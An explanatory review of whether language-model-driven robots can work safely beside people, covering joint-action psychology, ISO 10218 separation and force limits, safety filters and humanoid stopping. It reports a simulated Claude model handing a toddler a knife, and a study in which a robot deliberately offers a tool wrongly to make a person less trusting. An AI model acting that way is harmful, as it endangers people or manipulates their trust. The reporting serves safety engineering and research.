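# Can text-trained agents coordinate safely with people in shared physical space?

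## What working in the same space as a person requires

In human-robot collaboration, robots share a workspace and a task with people. Engineers have usually controlled these robots with code written for each task or with models trained on recordings of robots at work. Text-trained agents now make decisions for many robots instead. These agents are built on models that learned mainly from text, even if their makers later added images or robot movements to the training. Such models contain a lot of information about what people want and how they tend to behave. Whether that is enough to work safely within arm's reach of someone depends on what such work requires, which psychologists studied in pairs of people long before robots used language models.

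A person and a robot arm clearing a dinner table together must each get four things right. The first is *what* the other is doing, since a hand moving towards a half-full glass may be about to clear it or lift it for a drink. The second is *where* the other will move, since the person's forearm may cross the arm's path on the way to a plate that is nowhere near it. The third is *when*, because a corner of the table that is free now may have a hand in it half a second later. The fourth, if they lift a loaded tray together, is *how much force* to use, which must be enough to carry a share of the weight but not so much that the tray tips onto the person. Getting three of these right does not make up for getting the fourth wrong. For example, an arm whose software correctly infers that the person wants a plate can still hit her wrist if the timing is wrong.

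Sebanz and Knoblich (2009), in *Prediction in Joint Action*, describe how people acting together predict what a partner will do, when and where. When two people change a bed, each wants to know whether the other will start with the pillow or the blanket. They must lift and lower the blanket at the same moment or it slips from someone's hands, and the job is easiest if they hold it at opposite ends. Their list doesn't include force, but later work does. Vesper, Abramova and colleagues (2017), in *Joint Action*, describe "haptic coupling", in which partners exchange information through touch or through an object they both hold. Someone carrying one end of a sofa feels which way the other carrier is moving and how fast. In one experiment, pairs balancing a pole together strengthened the force feedback between them to keep the interaction smooth. Force needs separate attention when the partner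 is a robot, because a motor can press harder than a body can tolerate.

### How people coordinate their movements

Psychologists call the table scene joint action. In *Joint action*, Sebanz, Bekkering and Knoblich (2006) define it as social interaction in which two or more individuals coordinate what they do in space and time to change the environment. In their account, success depends on sharing representations (roughly, having the same objects and task in mind), predicting what the partner will do, and combining the expected effects of both people's actions into one plan.

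Sharing representations starts with looking at the same things. In an experiment by Clark and Krych, which Sebanz and colleagues recount, one person gave instructions while another built a Lego model. Pairs took longer and made more errors when the instructor could not see the builder's workspace. Talking presumably helped, but it did not fully make up for the missing view.

Prediction matters because two people often have very little time to coordinate their movements. Sebanz and Knoblich put the window at a few hundred milliseconds or less in many cases, so a partner who waits to see a movement before responding will often be late. People watching someone stack blocks look ahead to the next grip, just as they do when they stack blocks themselves. Sebanz and Knoblich favour action simulation as the explanation, meaning that the observer's own motor system runs a version of the movement being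 watched and so predicts it. Dart players provided some support for this when they watched only the first part of a throw on video and predicted where the dart would land more accurately if the throw was their own.

If forecasts improve as the two bodies become more alike, a robot arm is at a disadvantage because it has neither a person's muscles nor a person's joints. The person may be at a disadvantage too. Sebanz and Knoblich mention unpublished data in which people took no account of a partner's task once a machine controlled the partner's actions. Unpublished laboratory results from before 2009 are weak evidence, but if something similar happens in a kitchen, the person will predict the robot's actions less well than a human helper's, and the robot will have to compensate.

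People also have to learn to adjust to a partner, and this seems to depend more on feedback than on discussion. Knoblich and Jordan asked participants to keep a circle on top of a target that moved across a screen and turned abruptly at the edges. Some participants worked alone with an acceleration key and a deceleration key. Others worked in pairs, with one key each, and could not see their partner. The pairs did worse than the individuals at first and caught up with practice, but only if each partner heard a tone when the other pressed a key.

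In *A minimal architecture for joint action*, Vesper, Butterfill and colleagues (2010) tried to specify the least that one participant needs in order to act jointly with another. Suppose two people lift a two-handled picnic basket into a car. Each must represent the goal (the basket in the car), her own task (raising one handle), and the fact that her task alone will not achieve the goal. They write this as "ME + X", where X may be another agent or some other force. In the basic case, neither person needs to represent what the other has to do, or even think of the other as an agent with intentions.

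Two processes use these representations. Monitoring checks whether the task and the goal are on course, and prediction estimates how the actions will unfold in the next few moments. The architecture also includes "coordination smoothers", which are ways of making coordination easier, such as exaggerating a movement or making it less variable so that the partner can anticipate it. These matter most when a participant has little information about the other's part.

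Some of the evidence for such a simple account comes from animals and small children. Chimpanzees can get food from a shelf that moves only if two of them pull the ends of a rope at about the same time. Vesper and colleagues point out that a chimpanzee could do this by waiting to pull until the rope went tense, without any idea of the other's task. Infants begin to build and play ball with others at around 12 to 18 months, when their theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants and intends, is far from complete. Adults also coordinate without meaning to. In a study that Sebanz and colleagues describe, pairs in rocking chairs were told to rock at their own preferred pace, but they fell into the same rhythm when they watched each other, even in chairs built to rock at different rates.

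Beliefs and intentions may still matter. Vesper and colleagues say only that the simplest joint actions can do without them, and they add that representing the partner's task is generally useful. A year earlier, two of the same authors, Sebanz and Knoblich, had suggested that deliberate joint action may require seeing others as intentional agents, so the theory is not settled on this point. It does seem clear that an agent can be good at reasoning about minds without being good at moving with someone, and the reverse. A robot with no theory of mind could carry its end of the basket, while one that can explain very well why its partner wants the basket moved could still drop it.

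### The kinds of text-trained agent and the jobs they do

A language model takes text as input and outputs text. A vision-language model (VLM) also takes images or video. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM trained further to output robot movements.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's current VLA, of the same name, on 10 November and claimed better dexterity, reliability and safety. The previous version could already control a five-fingered hand with 22 joints to tie knots and seal a ziplock bag, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. VLMs include Gemini Robotics ER 2, which is built for robots, and general-purpose models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Because these general-purpose models also accept images, "language model" now describes a way of using a system more than a separate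 product. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 works as a language model when an engineer asks it to write a robot program.

The same model can do different jobs inside a robot, and the job matters at least as much as the kind of model. As a *planner*, it chooses the steps and leaves the movement to another system. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) say their VLM talks with people, breaks a task into steps, follows progress on live video and hands motor execution to a VLA. Planning can also happen entirely in advance. *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that number of successes in physical trials across eight tasks on a two-armed robot, which ran programs developed with Claude Opus 5.5 without using the model during the work. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025)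 gives the language model a smaller part in a kitchen robot. The model translates speech and supplies common knowledge, while a separate reasoning program runs the robot and checks the model's answers against its own stored information about that particular kitchen.

A text-trained agent can also serve as the *human model*, the part of the software that predicts what a person thinks, feels or will do. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 86 studies of language models in robots that interact with people. One use it describes is the "zero-shot human model", a language model that simulates what the person would think, though it has not been trained on that person or task.

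An agent acting as a *safety monitor* watches the scene and calls for a stop. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. A safety monitor is different from a safety controller, the fast, separately verified part of a robot that limits speed and force regardless of the planner's commands. Google DeepMind makes this distinction in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, warning that its robotics models' ability to stop when people enter the work area is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

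The remaining role is *direct controller* of movement. VLAs are built for this, but general VLMs have started to do it too, sometimes better. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues note in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra has beaten the best VLAs at manipulation.

The four requirements apply to these jobs to different degrees. A planner that decides to clear the glasses before the plates mostly has to be right about what to do. A human model that predicts which way somebody will turn next also has to be right about where and, to some extent, when. A monitor fails if it stops the arm correctly but too late. Only the direct controller has to get all four right by itself, including the force.

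### Is knowledge from text enough?

The argument that training on text is sufficient begins with how much people have written down. Recipes, etiquette books, accident reports, novels and workplace manuals describe what people do at tables and why. A reader can learn from them that a half-full glass usually still belongs to someone, that a guest who folds her napkin has probably finished, and that a knife should be offered handle first. A robot with this knowledge starts out knowing much of what people do, which narrows down how they are likely to move. For example, someone reaching for a heavy dish on a high shelf will have her arms in fairly predictable places.

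That last step has experimental support. In their 2017 review, Vesper and colleagues describe pairs who had to jump forward over different distances and land at the same time, without seeing or hearing each other. Knowing how far their partner had to jump was enough for them to predict the partner's timing and adjust their own. A single sentence could have conveyed that distance. One can object that the jumpers still drew on a lifetime of physical experience to work out the timing from the distance. But this leaves open whether a model could learn the same relation from another source.

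Recent performance also supports the view that text training is enough. *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior* (Shaji, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a colour-matching game in which no player had all the tools needed to finish. The language-model agents in the game took their partners' perspective, planned around them and asked for clarification, though they had not been trained to do so. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports a test at Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4.7 operated a robot dog without human help and completed the tasks about 20 times faster than the fastest human team had. Less than a year earlier, the company's best model had got stuck connecting to the robot. If general training produces gains like these, a defender of this view can argue that text gives a model the understanding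 it needs and a camera supplies the rest.

The opposing argument is that more text of the same kind would not help, because people leave out the quantities that physical coordination depends on. A cookbook writer might tell readers to pass the dish, but not that the hands should meet 40 centimetres from the receiver's chest or how quickly the giver should loosen their grip. Writers omit such details because readers' bodies already supply them. This premise rests on everyday observation, not on a count of any training corpus, but it fits what psychologists say about talk between people. Sebanz and Knoblich observe that a football team can agree before the match on how it will score, and the striker may still miss the few hundred milliseconds in which the chance exists. Vesper and colleagues make the same point about piano duets, where no amount of discussion between the players produces the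 timing.

When Hansen and Xu tested how closely Gemini Robotics ER 2 could locate a critical moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, the average error was 0.96 seconds. That is several times longer than the window in which two people coordinate, though the comparison is only a rough guide because finding a moment in a video is not the same as anticipating a hand. InternetUA reported a similar weakness in *Claude перевершив людей у керуванні робопсом* (2026): Claude brought the robot dog to the ball but then could not nudge the ball accurately into place, which takes continuous feedback. The game that Shaji and colleagues used doesn't test for this weakness, since its players move around a two-dimensional grid by calling functions and never push against anything, but the human players still asked for quicker responses.

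The more troubling result concerns knowing *what* to do, where the case that text training is enough should be strongest. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models on six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers chose the scenarios to bring out failures, so these are not rates to expect in a home. Still, a model doesn't need a force sensor to know that toddlers should not have knives. The models handled this situation correctly in writing but did not do so reliably when they had to perceive the scene.

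It is hard to say how far this counts against training on text, rather than against the way a particular robot uses the model. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) reports a small test for the data company Toloka in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a two-armed robot. When the model chose preset motions from text descriptions, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at the simpler task. When it worked from vision and directed the movement itself, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at a harder task, compared with 30% for conventional control software, though the set-up had to be adjusted for the model's delay. With the same training, the model did far better once it no longer had to work through a verbal description of the scene or the motion.

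Much therefore depends on whether the model itself must contain the missing quantities. Someone who thinks text training is sufficient can accept that no text gives the right force for lifting a shared tray, and let a force sensor and a conventional controller determine it, provided the model has recognised that the person is still holding the other end. An opponent will reply that this arrangement fails whenever the model misjudges whether the person is holding on, or recognises it half a second late.

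## Dividing control between the language model and the safety controller

A language model may detect half a second late that someone is still holding the other end of a tray, so engineers have to decide which choices must never wait for it. Most designs assign the slow choices to the model, such as which object to fetch, what to do next, and whether a person nearby is helping or only passing. The safety controller determines how close the robot may come, how quickly it may move, and when it must stop, because these choices have to be made fast. Some choices fall in between, such as how stiff an arm should be near a hand, and designs differ mainly in how much control they give the model over these.

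Engineers split control into layers that run at different rates. A language-model planner may update its output about once a second. A motion controller sends commands to the joints tens or hundreds of times a second, and the control loops inside the motors often run about a thousand times a second.

*SafeHumanoid* (Mahmoud, Sam and colleagues, 2025) describes a Unitree G1 humanoid working at a table. Once or twice a second, the robot sends a camera image over Wi-Fi to a workstation, where a vision-language model fills in a fixed form with the task, the object, whether the object is fragile, and whether a person is present. Software then finds the closest match among 16 scenarios the team had tested beforehand and returns the settings stored with it, which are a speed and, for each of 14 arm joints, a stiffness and a damping value. The control loop runs on the robot itself, 50 times a second,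 using the latest settings it has received.

Stiffness determines how hard the arm pushes when something holds it off its path. In the simplest form, each joint's torque is the stiffness times the position error, plus the damping times the velocity error, plus a term that cancels gravity. A soft arm gives way when it runs into someone's wrist, instead of pushing on as a stiff arm would. When hands are in view, the stored settings lower the stiffness and raise the damping.

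In this design the model can only select a scenario from a menu, and never generates the numbers sent to the motors. The team checked the settings for every scenario for stability and against ISO guidance on force and speed. The robot falls back on a cautious profile if no scenario matches well, if two match equally, or if the network drops. The menu is small, though, with nine picking tasks, four handovers and three others. The fallback also doesn't catch confident mistakes, so a VLM that misses a hand behind a cereal box will select the stiffer settings for an empty table.

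In *GPTAlly*, Bastin, Hasegawa and colleagues give the language model more influence over the safety controller. Their system computes a danger score from the arm's speed and its distance to the nearest part of the person's body, and halts the arm when the score passes 0.8. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, interprets what the user says and supplies a factor between 0 and 2 that scales the score. This makes the arm more cautious around a nervous user, but it also lowers the score for a user who says she is very confident around robots, although her confidence has no effect on how hard the arm would hit her. GPT-4's factors followed roughly the same trend as those chosen by 32 survey participants, which is evidence that it can judge how safe people feel, not that it can judge how safe they are. A sounder design would let the model tighten the limits but loosen them only up to a fixed point.

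In *Safety-Aware LLM Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration in Manufacturing*, the language model itself sets the speed and force limits for the robot's next action. A VLM describes how far away the worker is, and the language model uses passages retrieved from safety standards to choose the limits. The paper reports correct behaviour in four test scenarios, including one in which a worker 0.29 metres away asks for a wrench, but four scenarios are very little evidence for a safety function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists both speed limiting and the protective stop at performance level d by default, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation.

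Even if the model can't change the safety limits, its other choices can still cause harm. A safety controller measures distance, speed and force. The Claude model that brought a simulated toddler a knife could have done so slowly and gently, within those limits. Mahmoud and colleagues make the related criticism that systems measuring only distance cannot tell a bystander from a collaborator. The controller will not catch errors in the model's choice of what to do, so these errors need their own tests.

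### Staying apart or touching gently

The limits come mostly from factory standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published new editions of ISO 10218 in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as its manufacturer sells it, and Part 2 covers the finished installation. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026), the 2011 editions did not cover robots that work alongside people, so ISO added a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, in 2016. Part 2 now contains most of that specification, which engineers still often cite by its old name.

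The new text treats the two main methods of protection differently. The annex on separation distance is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must apply it. The annex with the limits for physical contact is informative, which makes it guidance. According to IBF Solutions, the EU listed both parts of the standard as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer who follows them can now presume that the machine meets the legal safety requirements they cover.

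ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" in Part 2 because only an application can be collaborative. An application includes the robot, its task program and the objects it handles. This definition fits poorly with a text-trained planner. If an integrator has assessed an arm for clearing plates and the model, without being instructed to, has the arm pick up the bread knife, then on a strict reading the model has started a different application that nobody has assessed.

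ISO 10218 excludes household products, healthcare, service robots that the public can reach, and the hazards of a mobile platform's movement. Someone building a kitchen robot can borrow the standard's methods but cannot cite it as proof that the robot is safe.

*Speed and separation monitoring* keeps a gap between the person and the moving robot. In the factory cells that *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes, a laser scanner watches a protective field around the robot and a larger warning field around that. Once the person is inside the warning field, the controller multiplies the robot's normal speed by

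s = (d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀)

where d is the distance to the person, d₀ the edge of the protective field and d₁ the edge of the warning field. With edges at 1 metre and 2 metres, a person standing at 1.5 metres halves the speed. At 1 metre the robot stops.

*Power and force limiting* allows contact and keeps it mild enough not to injure. The calculation treats the part of the body that the robot hits as a mass on a spring. *Preliminary investigation of the design space of geared magnetorheological actuators* explains that the energy of the collision goes into compressing this spring, and that the peak force is generally the hardest limit to meet. If F is the largest force the body region may receive and k its stiffness, the spring can absorb F²/2k. Setting that equal to the energy of the impact gives the highest permitted speed:

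v_max = F / √(μk), with μ = m_r m_h / (m_r + m_h)

Here m_r is the effective mass of the robot at the point of contact and m_h is that of the body region. With a force limit of 150 newtons, a stiffness of 50 newtons per millimetre and 4 kilograms for each mass, the robot may move at about 0.47 metres per second. These inputs are round figures for illustration, not values from the standard. If the robot could hit a region four times as stiff, it would have to move at half that speed. An arm that works at the height of a seated person's face therefore needs a different speed limit from one that can only reach the person's forearm.

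The limits also depend on whether the person can get away. IBF Solutions distinguishes transient contact, where the robot pushes a person's arm aside, from quasi-static contact, where it clamps a hand against something. Pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, and force limits matter most for broad or padded surfaces. A dinner fork in the gripper can therefore make an otherwise gentle robot arm unacceptable, and the safety controller cannot account for the fork unless another part of the system has identified it.

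### What a slow model costs in distance

The size of the protective field follows from a short formula. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) recomputes it every tenth of a second:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z

S is the protective separation distance, the smallest gap that still lets the robot stop before contact. The person approaches at speed v_h and the robot at speed v_r. T_r is the reaction time, from when the person comes close to when the robot begins to brake, and T_s is the time it then takes to stop. The person keeps walking during both, while the robot travels at full speed during T_r and then covers the braking distance S_s. C allows for how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

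Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards her at 0.5. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react, then brakes to a stop in 0.3 seconds over 0.075 metres. In those 0.4 seconds she covers 0.64 metres, and the robot covers 0.05 metres before it starts braking. Adding the braking distance and 0.2 metres for C and Z combined gives a total of about 0.97 metres.

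Mahmoud and colleagues report delays of up to 1.4 seconds for their VLM. If the reaction time were 1.4 seconds, the person would cover 2.72 metres and the robot would cover 0.7 metres before braking. The total distance needed would be about 3.7 metres, which few kitchens could provide.

The longer distance applies only if the robot cannot stop until the model has answered. If a laser scanner triggers the stop, the model can take a minute to answer and the gap stays at 0.97 metres. Mahmoud and colleagues use their VLM to choose stiffness and speed, while separate distance-based safeguards cap the speed. Even so, the VLM's delay means that the arm may keep the stiffness it had for an empty table for up to 1.4 seconds after a hand appears.

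The figure of 1.4 seconds comes from a compressed model on a workstation in 2025 and does not generalize to all VLMs. At these speeds, every tenth of a second saved shortens the required gap by 21 centimetres, so a model that answered in half a second would need about 1.8 metres. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that the reaction time has to include the software's worst-case execution time, the sensor's update interval and the handling of hardware faults. A remote model that usually answers in 0.3 seconds but occasionally takes five must therefore be treated as a five-second model, unless the robot stops whenever the model misses a deadline.

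The other terms in the formula also change. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a robot that needs a gap of about 1.9 metres when new. When its reaction slows by 60 milliseconds, its brakes weaken and its sensors lose some accuracy, the required gap grows by 0.956 metres. Weaker braking accounts for 0.70 metres of this and the slower reaction for only 0.156. With a person 2 metres away, a robot still using the original figure would appear to have enough room but would be 0.86 metres too close. On these figures, the language model may not be the biggest concern in the formula.

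Under the formula, even a robot that is only about to start moving needs a separation of v_h × T_r plus the margins, or 0.36 metres with the fast reaction time and 2.44 metres with the slow one. If the controller must assume that a person could approach at walking pace, the robot cannot move towards anyone closer than that. Separation monitoring can therefore protect a person who walks past the table, but the robot has to rely on force limits when it lifts a tray with her or passes her a cup.

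### Filters and their limits

Stopping the arm is the crudest way to enforce such a limit. A *safety filter* between the planner and the motors checks each proposed movement and either rejects it or changes it as little as possible to meet the limit. It may slow the arm without changing its path, or route it further from the person.

Safety filters often use a control barrier function, a quantity h that stays positive as long as the robot is safe. The filter changes the proposed command as little as it can while keeping the rate of change of h above −αh, where α is a constant the engineer picks. Far from danger, h is large and almost any command passes. As h approaches zero, the filter permits less and less movement towards the safety limit, and at zero it permits none.

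*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) builds h from the smallest gap that would occur between the robot arm and the person if the arm braked now. The calculation assumes that the arm keeps its speed for the reaction time and then slows at a constant rate, while the person's acceleration stays constant. It then finds when the two would be closest. Because the forecast covers the whole stop, the arm begins to slow before the current distance looks dangerous. People's acceleration isn't constant, so the margin C has to cover the resulting error.

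Critics of filters usually object that they act too late and too bluntly. If a planner doesn't account for the person, it keeps generating movements towards her and the filter keeps blocking them. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* reports that a fixed stop zone around a robot's entire reach causes frequent, needless stops. Its system instead uses spheres, centred on the parts of the arm, that grow as the robot speeds up and shrink as it slows. With these spheres, production took 11% longer than with no safety interventions, but less time than with a conventional method that slows the robot based on distance.

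The problem is worse when no safe command exists, because the safety controller can only choose among the movements that the plan leaves open. For example, a robot arm may be reaching over a seated guest for a dish, with a cupboard behind the arm, when the guest leans back. The arm will hit her if it continues, she will lean into it if it stops, and the cupboard blocks its retreat.

Those who accept the objection reply that the planner must also account for the limits. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) includes the speed limits from both separation monitoring and force limiting when replanning a path. In the worked example, the separation formula allows the robot to approach at about 0.3 metres per second when the gap is 0.7 metres. At that speed, a straight 1-metre path past the person takes about 3.4 seconds. A 1.4-metre detour that stays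 far enough away for the full 0.5 metres per second takes only 2.8 seconds, and the filter does not need to intervene.

A language model can help once the robot has stopped. In GPTAlly, GPT-4 uses the user's spoken preferences to choose whether the halted arm should wait, withdraw or go for a different object. Withdrawing lowers the danger score, so the arm can move again. The model chose correctly about 80% of the time. That is far too unreliable for triggering the stop, but it is tolerable here because a separate module keeps the target inside the workspace and away from the user. The filter is still needed, because a plan based on where a person was sitting a second ago may already be wrong.

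### When cutting the power makes things worse

All of this assumes that a stopped robot is safe. That is nearly always true for an arm bolted to a table, and the traditional emergency stop cuts the power. But a humanoid that balances on two legs falls over if its motors lose power, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap". Engineers distinguish a category 0 stop, which removes power at once, from a category 1 stop, which keeps power on until the machine has come to a controlled stop. A walking humanoid needs something like category 1, but it must also keep balancing after it halts. If the stop command arrives mid-step, while the robot is on one foot, it must first reach a stable stance.

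To find the gap, the Siemens team had a Unitree G1 robot pick up and put down a one-inch cube in a cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain guarded the open side. When somebody crossed it, an industrial safety computer wirelessly commanded the robot to stop and stay standing, and the robot could not resume until an operator reset the system. The robot also stood still if the connection failed.

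Engineers can use established methods to rate such a system up to the point where the command leaves the safety computer. In a comparable Siemens reference system, the detection stage has a calculated rate of about one dangerous failure per billion hours. After that point, the stop depends on the G1's own balancing software, which runs on an ordinary computer and has no such calculated rate. A humanoid therefore still lacks a certified stop even when the language model is removed from the stopping loop.

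Agility Robotics is an American company that makes humanoid robots for warehouses and factories. Its *Built for the Real World* reports that an earlier version of its robot Digit took safety commands from an external controller and fell when communication failed. The company then put a dedicated safety computer inside the robot and added a category 1 stop, but these robots still worked behind barriers.

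Digit 5, which Agility unveiled on 15 September 2026, is supposed to work safely alongside people. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the robot uses sensors and AI algorithms to detect people, and stops or sits down if it needs to avoid a collision. It also gives visible and audible signals before it moves. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, adds that it can step out of someone's way, and that its response depends on what kind of human presence it detects. In the company's promotional video, it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner, which reduces how far it could fall.

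This response doesn't require a language model, but it does put trained perception inside the safety function, since the robot has to recognise a person before it can sit down. Agility says that such perception models need measured failure rates and continued monitoring after deployment, and it is contributing to a separate ISO/IEC specification on AI in safety functions. Much of the evidence about Digit 5 so far is the company's own description. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the robot is due to ship in 2027 with a pendant from FORT Robotics that lets a supervisor stop it by hand. Agility uses "cooperative safety" to mean sharing a space at a safe distance, which is narrower than joint action and would not cover handing someone a plate.

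No published standard yet covers the balancing problem. When ISO proposed one, it explained that the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing robots, that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving about, and that the standard for service robots does not apply in industry. The resulting standard, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft in June 2026. It covers robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The draft leaves the integration of these robots into workplaces to a second part. It applies only to industrial sites where public access is excluded or restricted, so it would not cover a humanoid in a home either.

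### Using a language model to write the checks

A language model can also contribute to safety before the robot is switched on, by helping to turn standards, which are long prose documents, into conditions that a computer can check. The task suits a language model because it involves text, and there is time to correct mistakes while no one is next to the robot.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, gave a language model the role of a senior safety expert and had it interpret ISO 13849, the general standard for safety-related control systems. The model identified the quantities that matter, such as speed, delay and braking distance, and the method combined them into a condition on the distance d:

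d ≥ v_max × T_stop + 1.5 × d_brake

Ordinary code then checks the condition while the robot runs. It divides the workspace into a zone where the robot moves at full speed, one where it slows, and one where it makes a category 1 stop. Two identical small computers run this code in parallel, so one can continue if the other fails. The language model is not used at this stage, so its response time no longer matters.

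Huang and colleagues describe several related approaches. RAFT repeatedly prompts language models for regulatory knowledge and turns it into formal requirements and tests. Safety Chip translates safety instructions in everyday language into temporal logic, a notation for rules such as "never enter this area before the door is closed", and checks a language model's plans against them. SafeGate extracts constraints from an instruction and uses a logic solver to block dangerous commands. Because SafeGate and Safety Chip work on plans and commands, they could catch some of the errors about what to do that a distance check misses, provided someone has written the relevant rule.

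Many of these methods still need people to review and correct the output, and the wording of the prompt can change the result. The condition from Huang and colleagues contains the kind of mistake a reviewer should look for, and an engineer can find it in an afternoon by checking the condition against the ISO standard. They define v_max as the highest relative speed of person and robot, and T_stop as the delay in sensing and computing, excluding braking time. With the worked example's relative speed of 2.1 metres per second and delay of 0.1 seconds, the condition is satisfied at 0.32 metres, but the ISO formula requires 0.97. Most of the difference is the 0.48 metres that the person walks while the robot brakes, and the condition's extra margin of half a braking distance is too small to make up for it. If T_stop included the 0.3 seconds of braking, the same condition would require 0.95 metres.

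## Predicting what the person believes and will do

The separation formula assumes that a person might walk straight at the robot, whatever she intends. That is right for a safety controller, but a planner can avoid many needless stops with a better prediction of what she will do, so engineers give it a human model. If the model predicts that a guest is about to clear the glasses, the arm can begin with the plates at the other end of the table. Human models also estimate things that no camera can show, such as whether a person would trust the robot with a knife or knows that its arm is behind her.

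### Turning a scene into a probability

Zhang and Soh (2023), in *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, describe how a language model can do this job. Software writes out the scene and what has happened so far as a prompt. It then adds a question about the person with a fixed list of answers, such as "intervene" or "stay put", or a trust rating from 1 to 7. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. Because each permitted answer is a single token, the software can read off how likely the model makes each one. If s is the scene, h the history and f the step that turns them into text, the model supplies

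p_LM(z | f(s, h)) ≈ p(z | s, h)

where z is the action, belief or level of trust in question. The right-hand side describes real people, so only data from real people can show how good the approximation is.

Zhang and Soh's kitchen experiment shows how a planner can use such a prediction. A robot arm passes dirty utensils to a person at a sink, who can let the robot pass each item or fetch it herself. The robot earns a point for each item it passes with the clean handle towards her, and nothing for items she fetches. She doesn't know that it always drops the knife, which loses it 10 points. Before it reaches the knife, the robot may deliberately offer her the dirty end of the scissors, losing a point instead of gaining one, to make her warier of letting it pass the knife.

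If p is the probability that she fetches the knife herself, the robot loses an average of 10(1 − p) points on the knife. It loses 2 points by spoiling the scissors, so spoiling them is worthwhile only if it raises p by more than 0.2. The planner needs the human model to estimate that increase.

Roboticists could estimate such probabilities before they had language models. *Bayesian theory of mind* assumes that people act rationally on their beliefs and update those beliefs by the rules of probability. The robot watches what the person does and reasons backwards to her goal:

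p(goal | actions) ∝ p(actions | goal) × p(goal)

Suppose a guest who stands up is equally likely to be clearing the table or going for another drink. She then stacks two plates, which people do six times as often when they are clearing. The probability that she is clearing rises from 50% to 86%. An engineer has to supply the possible goals and the figure of six. Doing this for a whole household is a lot of work, and the model will be wrong about anyone whose goal is not listed. But when a prediction is wrong, the engineer can find out which assumption caused the error.

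Explicit models can also track beliefs. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, a 2026 paper, a robot passively monitors someone in a household and estimates her beliefs about the household separately from its own. In tests with a simulated person, the robot's estimate matched her beliefs more closely than her beliefs matched the truth, so the robot could tell when she was mistaken and might need help. However, the method assumes that she notices everything in view and recognises objects just as the robot does, and neither assumption holds when someone is looking for her keys on a crowded worktop.

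Other human models learn from recordings of people, with few assumptions about how minds work. They need a lot of data, and recording people working next to robots is expensive. Even so, Shaji and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Carroll and colleagues in which agents trained with a model of human behaviour worked better with imperfect human partners than agents that had practised only with copies of themselves. Zhang and Soh describe a hybrid method called MIRROR, which starts from the robot's model of itself and adjusts it to an individual with a small amount of data. This is a little like the action simulation that psychologists propose people use.

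A language model is attractive because it needs neither hand-written probabilities nor new recordings. But nobody can trace a bad prediction to the assumption that produced it, and rewording the prompt may change the prediction.

### How close early language models came

Zhang and Soh compared two models that are now several generations old, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the much smaller FLAN-T5, with models that other researchers had built for each dataset. In MANNERS-DB, people look at pictures of a robot in a simulated living room and rate from 1 to 5 how socially appropriate an action would be. GPT-3.5 had an average error (root mean square) of 0.737, compared with 0.764 for the purpose-built model. The Trust-Transfer dataset records how people's trust changes after they watch a robot succeed or fail at a task. On this dataset, GPT-3.5 and the purpose-built model had nearly the same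 error, at 0.158 and 0.159. These results were impressive for models with no training on either task.

GPT-3.5 had a weakness with space that the averages did not show. It did better than the purpose-built model when the robot worked in a circle around itself, but worse when the robot worked in a particular direction, which the picture marked with an arrow. GPT-3.5 was good at judging whether the robot should carry small objects past people, but in about half of the cases where it rated vacuuming as acceptable, most of the human raters disagreed.

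Zhang and Soh then checked the vacuuming and mopping errors by hand and found 56 scenes in which the robot would clearly invade somebody's personal space. When they asked both models whether the robot's working area intruded on anyone, both answered wrongly all 56 times. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-3.5 answered 15 of the 56 correctly. In one answer, it correctly noted that the nearest person was 0.53 metres from the robot and that the working area extended 2 metres, but concluded that the robot would not intrude.

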